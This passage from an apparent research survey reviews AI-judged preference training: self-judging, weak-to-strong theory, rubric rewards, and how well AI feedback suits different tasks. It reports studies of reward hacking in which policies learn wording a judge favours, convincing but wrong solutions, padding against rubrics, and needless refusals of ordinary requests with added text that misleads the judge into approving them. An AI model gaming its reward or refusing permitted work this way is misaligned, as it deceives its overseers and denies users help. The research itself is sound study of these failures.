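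The method failed where the policy was overconfident. On one dataset, Qwen's answers reached 50% accuracy only when 29 of its 32 samples agreed, so a cut-off of 20 rewarded many wrong answers, and the trained model scored 3.4 points lower than with the answer key. Raising the cut-off to 27 fixed this, but choosing that cut-off requires some labelled examples. Better graders also had a small advantage over the policy's own vote. On average, training with Sonnet as the grader scored 2.0 points higher, and training with the judge that saw the reference scored 3.1 points higher.

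Leading developers already use policies to judge themselves. Agnihotri and Kapoor note that DeepSeek-V4 serves as its own reward model, guided by written grading criteria, and that Kimi K2 learned partly from its own comparisons between answers. A policy has the same blind spots when it judges its own answers, so this training can make it more consistent but is unlikely to correct a mistake it makes every time.

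### When the score rises and quality doesn't

Reward hacking, also called overoptimisation, happens because training rewards whatever scores well, and exploiting a judge's mistakes is often easier than producing better work. In one automated improvement loop described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a score's rise from 23 to 80 percent looked like real progress, but it happened because the outputs had picked up wording that the judge favoured.

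Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured the effect on school mathematics problems, where an answer key can check the judge. The judges saw each problem and a proposed solution, but no reference answer. The table follows a policy with 1.5 billion parameters over 150 training steps, on 200 test problems:

| Reward from | Answers the judge accepts, start to end | Answers that are correct, start to end |
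|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Answer key | – | 61% → 65% |

With every judge, training made the policy's solutions more convincing to the judge but no more accurate. The 7B judge, for example, accepted a solution in which every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. On a larger test, training with the answer key raised accuracy by 5.4 points, so the policy had room to improve. A smaller policy, with 0.5 billion parameters, made no detectable gain even with the answer key, so the judge can't be the only reason it failed to improve.

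Wang also asked whether the damage depends on the judge's ability or on its lead over the policy. Across 12 combinations, judges that were better at separating right solutions from wrong ones were fooled less in the end. The judge's lead over the policy had no clear relationship with how much it was fooled, but 12 combinations are too few to rule one out.

Wang's runs tested unfavorable conditions, with no drift penalty and mostly weak judges. Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment used much larger, calibrated judges, and its policy nearly matched one trained on the answer key.

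Larger judges keep improving a policy for longer. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), judges that answered without reasoning kept improving a 4-billion-parameter policy even when they were larger than the policy. Doubling the judge's size raised the policy's rating by about 136 Elo points, roughly a 69 percent win rate against the policy trained with the smaller judge. Judges that reasoned before answering also improved with size, but less steadily, and the 8-billion-parameter judge slightly outperformed the 14-billion-parameter one.

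### Reasoning judges where nobody can check the answer

An answer key can expose overoptimisation in mathematics, but most preference training doesn't have one. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, in place of an answer key. It rated answers to general requests from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its ratings. Some of these judges reasoned before scoring, and others scored immediately. The researchers then trained policies against the small judges and had gpt-oss-120b grade the results.

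| Judge used in training | Agreement with the strong judge | Policy's grade from the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | 0.90 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned without examples | 0.86 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the strong judge | 0.86 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the strong judge | 0.89 | Kept rising |

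A judge's agreement with the strong judge before training did not predict how good the resulting policies would be. The 4B reasoning judge agreed with the strong judge slightly less than the 14B judge did, yet its policies kept improving by the strong judge's standard. Among judges without reasoning, larger ones led to a higher peak and a later decline, but neither size nor a drift penalty prevented the decline. The length of the reasoning also mattered, since a judge that wrote about 43 tokens before each score produced worse policies than one that wrote about 980.

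The answers behind these results weaken the seemingly strong case for reasoning judges. The Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge learned to refuse ordinary requests and add text that misled judges into approving the refusal. The researchers inspected more than 100 answers and found this pattern in all of them. They rewrote the strong judge's instructions several times to warn it about the pattern, without success.

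The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark graded by GPT-4.1, this small model scored 89.6 percent and ranked above Gemini 2.5. A policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge scored 90.8 percent using a similar trick.

The small judges that copied the strong judge's reasoning may also have copied its weaknesses. A policy that exploited those weaknesses would then get high grades from both. The other small judges had different weaknesses, so the strong judge detected when a policy exploited them. If so, the rising grades in the table are not evidence of better answers, and "kept rising" is the more worrying result because the developer could not have seen the problem from the scores.

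The experiment used relatively small policies and up to 1,200 training steps, and the two Qwen policies did not reach the same benchmark scores. It still shows that a second AI judge is a weak safeguard, whereas a person who asked for an essay would have noticed a refusal immediately.

### Strong students of weak teachers

Theory gives more reason for hope about learning from an imperfect judge. Weak-to-strong generalization is the finding that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can outperform the weaker model. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts that, in the original experiments, a GPT-4-level model trained only on labels from a GPT-2-level model recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them.

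A simple version of the theory uses squared error. Let $f^*$ be the true labels, $f_w$ the weak teacher's labels, and $f_s$ the closest fit to the teacher's labels that the student can represent. Suppose the student can represent the truth, and can also represent any average of two functions it can represent. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f_s-f^*)^2\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[(f_w-f^*)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(f_s-f_w)^2\big].$$

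The last term is the misfit, the average squared difference between the student and its teacher. The student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least this amount, so if the teacher's error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.06, the student's error is at most 0.04. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) links the gain to misfit under weaker assumptions that don't include the averaging condition.

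The inequality helps explain why a judge's scattered errors do less harm than its consistent biases. A student can't reproduce scattered errors on new examples, so the misfit is large. It can easily copy the judge's preference for longer answers, so the misfit is small and the student keeps the bias. Yue and Vance's policies behaved much like this, although they learned by reinforcement rather than by fitting labels.

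The gains can be large in idealised models. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analyse simple two-layer networks and find a setting where the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error tenfold cuts the student's a hundredfold. They also find settings with no improvement. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proves that a student can beat its teacher even when both have the same capacity and training method, though in some cases only if the number of labels falls within a certain range.

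*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) shows that, with plenty of data, the student corrects the teacher's errors early in training. It also shows that too much training can make the student worse again, which is another reason to stop early.

Xu and colleagues' analysis also suggests that students trained with cross-entropy may do better if their predictions are more confident. This makes sense when each question has one right answer and the teacher's uncertainty reflects only its weakness. It would be harmful for preferences on which people split 70–30, because the student should also learn how divided people are.

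A developer can also discard labels that the teacher probably got wrong. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses the weak teacher's activations to predict whether each of its labels is correct, then trains the strong model only on the most trustworthy ones.

These theorems assume that the teacher labels a fixed set of examples. They apply fairly well to DPO or to training a reward model, but not to reinforcement learning against a live judge, where the policy keeps producing new answers and training favours any that the judge overrates.

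### When a policy can outgrow its judge

A policy can become better than its judge at a task, because recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. Suppose a policy is right 60 percent of the time, and the judge accepts 90 percent of its right answers and 30 percent of its wrong ones. Then 82 percent of the accepted answers are right (0.54/(0.54 + 0.12)). Training on them can improve the policy even if the judge could answer only half the questions correctly itself.

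The advantage depends on the judge continuing to catch wrong answers. If the policy learns to write wrong answers that the judge accepts 90 percent of the time, only 60 percent of rewarded answers are right, and the reward no longer helps tell right answers from wrong ones. In Wang's experiments, judges other than the 7B one ended up accepting 76 to 99 percent of wrong answers.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the policy and the weaker 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The policy started slightly below the judge's level at the task and soon passed it. In debate, a second model argues about the answer, which can point the judge to errors it would have missed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight games. In that study, debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised model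 grew stronger.

Another safeguard is to have the judge work out its own answer before it sees the policy's. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) recommends this because using more judges, or more varied ones, won't fix the problem when checking an answer is harder than finding a plausible one. It adds that a better reward can only bring out abilities the policy already has.

A policy can become more accurate than its judge when it already produces some better answers, the judge can identify them, and the judge's mistakes are too scattered for the policy to learn. It will probably stop improving once the judge can't detect its remaining mistakes. The developer may not notice that it has stopped, because when a policy is as accurate as its judge, using the judge to help measure it reduces the number of verified answers needed by at most half.

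### Is the human ceiling higher?

Whether a model can ultimately get better with human feedback or AI feedback depends on the goal. If the goal is an answer that people prefer, human labels measure it directly. Enough labels from the right people introduce no bias, whereas an AI judge can only approximate those people's preferences. With few human labels, though, the AI-trained policy may still be better, because random error in the labels can do more harm than the judge's bias.

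People have no such advantage when the goal is a correct answer. Annotators miss errors in subjects they don't know, and a policy trained on their choices learns to produce errors that they miss. In Lee and colleagues' study, RLHF summaries sometimes included plausible details that were not in the original post when the RLAIF summaries did not. A check of 70 examples found no significant difference, so this is only weak evidence. On difficult technical questions, a capable AI judge that can run checks may well be able to train a better model than human annotators can.

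Overoptimisation is also a risk with human labels, because in RLHF the policy trains against a reward model and not directly against people's judgments. Developers can collect new human labels on the policy's latest answers, but this is far slower than having an AI judge score them.

The most useful difference between people and AI judges is in the mistakes they make. A few people reading the policy's answers during training could catch failures that more AI judges would probably miss.

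## Which tasks AI feedback suits

AI feedback suits a task when four conditions hold, and each of them follows from how the method works.

AI feedback suits a task only if judging an answer is easier than writing one. Otherwise, the judge is little help once the policy can do the task as well as the judge can.

The developer must also be able to write down the criterion. Human annotators understand much of what people want from an answer without being told. An AI judge has only its prompt and the priorities it learned in training, and Cao and colleagues found that these priorities differ between judges.

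For a task to suit AI feedback, people should largely agree on how to apply the criterion. If they split 70–30 and the judge returns the same near-certain verdict every time, the feedback won't reflect the minority's view.

Finally, people have to be able to spot-check the verdicts. A developer who checks 100 randomly chosen pairs has a 95 percent chance of seeing an error at least once if it affects 3 percent of pairs. Those 3 percent may include every pair of one kind, which is how Yue and Vance's policies lost a whole category of questions. It therefore makes sense to sample each kind of prompt separately.

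### Harmlessness under written rules

Harmlessness, the task for which Anthropic designed Constitutional AI, meets these conditions better than most tasks. Asking whether a reply explains how to make a weapon is narrower than asking which of two replies is better, and recognising such instructions takes less knowledge than writing them. The judge applies a rule the developer chose instead of predicting what the public would prefer, so anyone who has read the rule can check the verdict.

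In Lee and colleagues' comparison, harmlessness was the only task where AI labels beat human ones. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) adds some evidence that people agree on harmlessness cases. Two annotators used written criteria to compare records of AI agents at work, and their choices on 51 pairs about refusing unsafe requests had a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. Those pairs had already passed a consistency check by AI judges, so they were probably clearer than average.

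Rules work better for deciding whether to refuse than for deciding how to refuse. In many of the pairs that annotators disagreed on in *Diverging Preferences*, both responses were refusals and differed only in manner. A rule against harm also rewards a policy for refusing everything, so developers train on helpfulness at the same time.

Some safety questions depend too much on the situation for a general rule. For example, whether an AI agent should share someone's personal details depends on who is asking and why. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) therefore collects people's opinions on each training prompt. Two to six people compare two reference answers to the prompt and note what each leaked or left out. The judge then uses these notes when it scores the policy's new answers to the same prompt.

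### Open-ended help

An early study from Tencent shows how much a judge's reliability can vary within general assistance. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, used GPT-3.5 to label answers to 18,500 Chinese and English prompts. People then checked 500 pairs from each main category. The table shows how often the AI label matched theirs, leaving out ties, so guessing would give about 50 percent:

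| Kind of prompt | Basic labelling | Hybrid labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 78% | 78% |
| Mathematics | 56% | 80% |
| Multiple choice | 48% | 82% |
| Reasoning, reading comprehension, summaries | 57% | 57% |
| All | 59% | 68% |

Basic labelling, in which the judge reasons and then scores both answers in both orders, failed on problems that have a right answer. The judge favoured detailed and polished answers whether or not they were correct.

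In the hybrid method, the judge first compares each final answer with a stored correct one. A correct answer beats a wrong one, and two wrong answers count as a tie, which has no effect on training. The judge compares the reasoning only when both answers are correct. The improvement in the table therefore came mostly from giving the judge the solution.

Li and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter policy on each set of labels and had about 20 people review the results on 240 prompts. Reviewers preferred the policy trained on basic labels to the starting model 58 percent of the time, but they found only 58.3 percent of its replies satisfactory, compared with 62.9 percent for the starting model. For example, when asked for the next line of a classical poem, the policy recited a long passage and added an inaccurate commentary. Reviewers preferred the policy trained on hybrid labels to the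 starting model 57 percent of the time and found 65.0 percent of its replies satisfactory.

Those changes amount to 11 fewer satisfactory replies and 5 more, so they could be due to chance. The benchmark results are stronger evidence. After 360 training steps, the average score on four tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics had fallen from 47.3 to 39.4 with basic labels but stayed at 47.3 with hybrid ones, so the better labels mainly prevented damage. The share of satisfactory mathematics replies was 25 percent before training and after training with either kind of label.

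GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and current judges would do better on all these categories. But the study still shows why a developer should ask reviewers whether an answer is good enough as well as which answer they prefer. A win rate can rise because acceptable answers became more attractive, even if other answers became wrong.

### Mathematics and code

A program should replace the AI judge wherever it can check the answer. Such a checker compares a final number with the known solution or runs code against a set of tests. Its verdict doesn't depend on how convincing the answer sounds, so a policy can't raise its reward by writing more persuasively, the way policies did in Wang's experiments on judge hacking. A checker also produces no confidence estimate that could be too high, and it takes very little compute to run.

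Checkers make mistakes too. An answer key can reject correct answers, as one did in Yue and Vance's experiments, and an incomplete set of tests can pass faulty code. Checkers also don't assess an answer's reasoning or clarity, so a judge can still add information. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes one project that used written criteria to penalise spurious steps in mathematical solutions, and another in which combining checkers for closed problems with written criteria for open ones worked better than using either alone.

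### Medicine and law

In specialist work, an AI judge's reliability seems to depend largely on whether it has something to compare the answer with. Judges do well on narrow tasks, such as those in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), where GPT-5.1 extracted diagnoses from text and recorded whether a model had echoed a clinician. When an experienced clinician checked its work, precision was at least 0.95 and recall at least 0.96 on every such task.

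AI judges also mark short answers fairly well when they have a reference answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians and nine AI judges marked answers to 3,800 exam-style questions, with the correct answer in view. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' consensus at a kappa of 0.694, compared with 0.709 for a physician measured against the others.

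The study also found two weaknesses in the AI judges that this average does not show. Four of the five models that had written answers rated their own answers more favourably than judges from other model families rated them. Physicians declined to give a verdict more often on harder questions, while seven of the nine AI judges declined in at most 0.51 percent of cases.

Judges do much worse when they have to notice that something is missing. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three models could detect when answers to patients left out important information. Their AUROC for separating complete from incomplete answers was between 0.49 and 0.66, at best a little better than guessing. To catch 90 percent of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90 percent of all answers.

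Even when a model judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on the reason only a quarter of the time. In one case about exercise during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, and the judge wanted one about conditions such as preeclampsia. To find an omission, a judge has to work out what a complete answer would contain, so judging completeness is hardly easier than writing the answer. The three judges were GPT-5 Mini and two older 70-billion-parameter models, and a stronger judge might do better.

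Broader reviews also report mixed results. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) covers 134 studies and finds that AI judges agree moderately to strongly with experts in many settings, but that agreement varies widely between tasks. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites one study in which AI judges' ratings differed substantially from those of more than 400 physicians, and another in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. It recommends validating a judge separately on each criterion.

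In law, a reference answer helps most where the task has a definite result. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LegalRewardBench*, collected 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks and measured how often judges picked the better one. The figures are for Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate judge they tested:

| Legal task | Without reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling and applying rules | 91.8% | 94.9% |
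| Extracting information from documents | 81.4% | 90.1% |
| Analysing facts and evidence | 87.0% | 89.0% |
| Predicting sentences and outcomes | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Drafting documents | 82.7% | 85.5% |

On drafting, the reference lowered the accuracy of two of the five judges tested, GPT-4o by 3 points and Kimi K2.5 by 5. This may be chance, since there were only 124 drafting pairs, but it could also be because a good indictment doesn't have to resemble the reference. All these accuracy figures are probably too high, because an AI model scored most of the answers first, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear gap in score where a person agreed with the model's choice. Reward models trained on general preferences were at most 78 percent accurate, below the best general models.

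AI judges can also be too strict or too lenient. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge with human raters on answers to questions that had an official solution. They agreed on 88 percent of the answers. In nearly all the other cases, the judge rejected an answer that people accepted, often because it was correct but vague. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4o marked long answers from a Polish legal exam and scored them all higher than the examining committee did, although it had the criteria and the correct analysis. It missed many of the weaknesses in legal reasoning that the committee listed.

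Pooling judges may help with such essays. *GPBam* (2026) cites a study of German exam scripts in which three pooled judges agreed with expert marks better than the best single judge did, by up to 0.15 in weighted kappa.

But pooling AI judges' marks can't recover an opinion that none of those marks reflect. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) compared the marks that three Thai bar examiners and 26 AI judges gave the same 15 essays. The examiners and AI judges broadly agreed on ten essays, where the official regulation settled the mark. On the question answered by the other five, candidates could reach the right conclusion without citing the decisive legal provision, and the regulation didn't cover how to mark such essays. Two examiners gave them 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or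 2. Of the 26 AI judges, 22 gave marks close to those of the first two examiners, and none reproduced the third examiner's marks.

The split comes from one question and one dissenting examiner, so it may not be typical. But it shows how a standard way of choosing a judge can go wrong. A developer who picks the judge that agrees best with the panel's average will exclude any judge that marks like the minority.

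### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric breaks a vague criterion into smaller ones that a judge can check separately. In Lambert's example, a user requests five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit, and the judge checks whether the answer names exactly five and whether each comes from a different culture and period. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model reads a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 such criteria for each prompt, marking each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

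During training, the judge decides whether each criterion holds. If all the weights are positive, the reward is

$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 if not. This limits the damage from overconfidence. With ten equally weighted criteria, one mistaken verdict changes the reward by 0.1, however certain the judge was.

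The policy can still learn which criteria the judge accepts too easily. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as judge. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the policy had just begun to earn credit for and measured how many a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected.

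With the weak judge, the rejected share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent and didn't grow. Both judges wrongly marked a criterion as met when the answer satisfied only part of it, only implied the required point, or was on the right topic but too imprecise. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge lost a quarter of its gain after step 200, while the one trained with the strong judge kept improving.

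A stronger judge didn't fix gaps in the rubric. When strong AI judges compared whole answers without the rubric, they preferred the original model to the trained one. Training had made answers more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. One would expect this from criteria that mostly reward an answer for containing something. Adding material can then only raise the reward, and a false statement doesn't reduce it unless a criterion mentions it.

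Human preferences can help improve rubrics. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trained a model to write rubrics that fit people's choices between research reports. An agent trained with these rubrics scored higher on a research-report benchmark than agents trained with general human-written rubrics or rubrics from GPT-5.

### Style and taste

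Style is a harder case, because readers recognise good prose more easily than they can define it. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, Qian (2026) tried to make a 0.6-billion-parameter model write Chinese that sounds less artificial. Qian first tested whether the AI judge could tell human writing from a model's. The judge was right on all 16 pairs, and in a pilot on similar material, AI judges did better than the one human rater. Qian calls this judge calibrated, but the test measures only its accuracy.

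Two rewards based on measurable features failed. The first favoured text that, when read aloud by a computer, had pauses and pitch close to those of human writing. In 16 blind comparisons, people chose the higher-scoring text 8 times and the judge chose it 9 times. The second reward combined 18 features of the text, such as stock phrases, with weights fitted to the judge's choices. On new prompts, the judge preferred the highest-scoring text to the lowest-scoring one only 62.5 percent of the time, which could be chance. The reasons it gave included coherence and factual accuracy, which the features didn't measure.

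Using the judge's choices directly as DPO labels worked better. Qian kept only the pairs where the judge gave the same verdict in both orders and trained on 89 of them. In 24 new comparisons, the judge preferred the trained model 18 times and the original twice, with four ties. The trained model also stopped repeating itself.

A second run with 240 pairs then produced texts of about 75 characters where the prompt had asked for 300. The judge had chosen the shorter text in 68 percent of pairs, and DPO turned that leaning into a rule. Qian repaired much of the damage by adding a term that keeps the preferred texts themselves likely:

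$$L=L_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x),$$

where $|y_w|$ is the preferred text's length. With α at 0.3 the improvement in style disappeared. With 0.1 most of it remained, and the typical text had 156 characters, compared with 237 before any training.

All the win rates come from 24 comparisons on eight prompts, and the same judge model supplied the labels and graded the results. The win rates show that the policy learned to produce responses the judge prefers. It is unknown whether human readers prefer them too, and Qian calculates that detecting a 60–40 human preference would take about 300 comparisons.

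AI judges' preferences may not match what readers reward in practice. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit and ranked answers to the same question by their votes. Four AI judges tried to reproduce these rankings, four answers at a time. Their average rank correlations with the votes ranged from −0.13 to 0.18, and they picked the top answer 8 to 16 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing.

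The researchers also asked models to write answers aimed at different levels of popularity. When aiming for higher popularity, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. On the real platforms, popular answers tended to have emotional appeal and memorable expression, while explicit logic was weakly associated with lower popularity.

Votes measure quality imperfectly because they also depend on when an answer appeared and who saw it. When 100 people compared AI answers with matched real ones, they preferred the AI answer 60 percent of the time, even though they nearly always thought the real one sounded more human. A judge that favours orderly explanation may predict side-by-side choices fairly well but popularity badly. Most preference training uses side-by-side choices, so it will push a policy towards the orderly style.

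### Sending hard pairs to people

Most datasets contain some pairs that suit an AI judge and some that don't, so a developer can send the first kind to the judge and the rest to people. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more and an AI label less than a cent. At one dollar and one cent per label, 10,000 pairs would cost about $1,100 if people labeled a tenth of them and the judge labeled the rest, compared with $10,000 if people labeled them all.

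To divide labeling between humans and AI, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preferences*, trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform after training on a given mixture of human and AI labels. They then chose the mixture with the highest predicted performance. The resulting reward models were better than those trained on either kind of label alone. Prompts of moderate complexity, or with moderate safety concerns, benefited most from human labels.

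*RLTHF* (2025) selects pairs for people to check after the judge has labelled everything. It trains a reward model on the AI labels and sorts the pairs by how strongly the model's scores support each label. Labels with strong support are probably correct. Pairs whose labels have the least support are probably hard or mislabelled, so people check those. This can catch scattered errors but not a consistent bias, because the reward model learns the bias too. Developers therefore still need a random sample of human labels.

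Routing hard pairs to human annotators also helps less when the pairs are hard because people disagree about them. Suppose a fifth of all pairs are hard, and a judge matches the majority view on 95 percent of the easy pairs and 60 percent of the hard ones, or 88 percent overall. If a single annotator matches the majority on 90 percent of the hard pairs, routing those pairs raises the overall rate to 94 percent. If people split 65–35 on the hard pairs, a single annotator matches the majority only 65 percent of the time, so the overall rate rises only to 89 percent. The developer would also need several votes per pair to learn anything about the split.

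Another option is to include human labels in the judge's prompt. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave AI judges the guidelines its human annotators used, up to eight pairs that people had labelled, and tags for how objective and how controversial each case was. Developers could also use such tags to choose which pairs people should label.

### What laboratories disclose

Developers' documents suggest that dividing feedback methods by task is now standard practice. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says that DeepSeek uses rule-based checkers and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the policy judges its own answers against written rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains both its judging and its writing. The report says this needs only a small set of varied human annotations.

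*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also finds rubric-like criteria in the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3. GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-play include creativity, expressiveness and consistency over long conversations. These are matters of taste, so a judge's ratings of them are hard to check. The survey adds that developers often document these practices only partly.

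American companies disclose less detail. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used in reinforcement learning, but that entry omits whether people or models supplied it. Lambert reports that Anthropic still uses Constitutional AI and that NVIDIA combines purchased human preferences with AI feedback. He also says that companies widely regard human data as a major technical advantage, although no published study has measured the best balance of human and AI feedback across many kinds of task. He advises starting with AI feedback and expecting to add human feedback as a project grows.

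### Suitability by task

The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above and assume a strong current judge.

| Task | Suitability of AI feedback | Main risk | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness under written rules | Good | Needless or preachy refusals | Read refusals of ordinary requests |
| Open-ended help | Good for clarity, weaker for facts | Polished answers with errors | Ask whether answers are satisfactory, by kind of prompt |
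| Mathematics and code | Use a checker, with a judge for explanations | Narrow answer keys, thin tests | Inspect a sample of accepted and rejected answers |
| Medicine and law, short answers with a reference | Fairly good | Rejecting correct answers in other words | Experts re-mark a random sample |
| Medicine and law, open answers | Poor without experts | Missed omissions, lost minority views | Experts validate each criterion |
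| Long reports scored by rubric | Fair | Padding and unpenalised false statements | Compare whole answers without the rubric |
| Style and taste | Uncertain | The judge's own taste, carried to extremes | Blind comparisons by intended readers |
| Questions on which people divide | Poor | One view presented as consensus | Several votes per pair |
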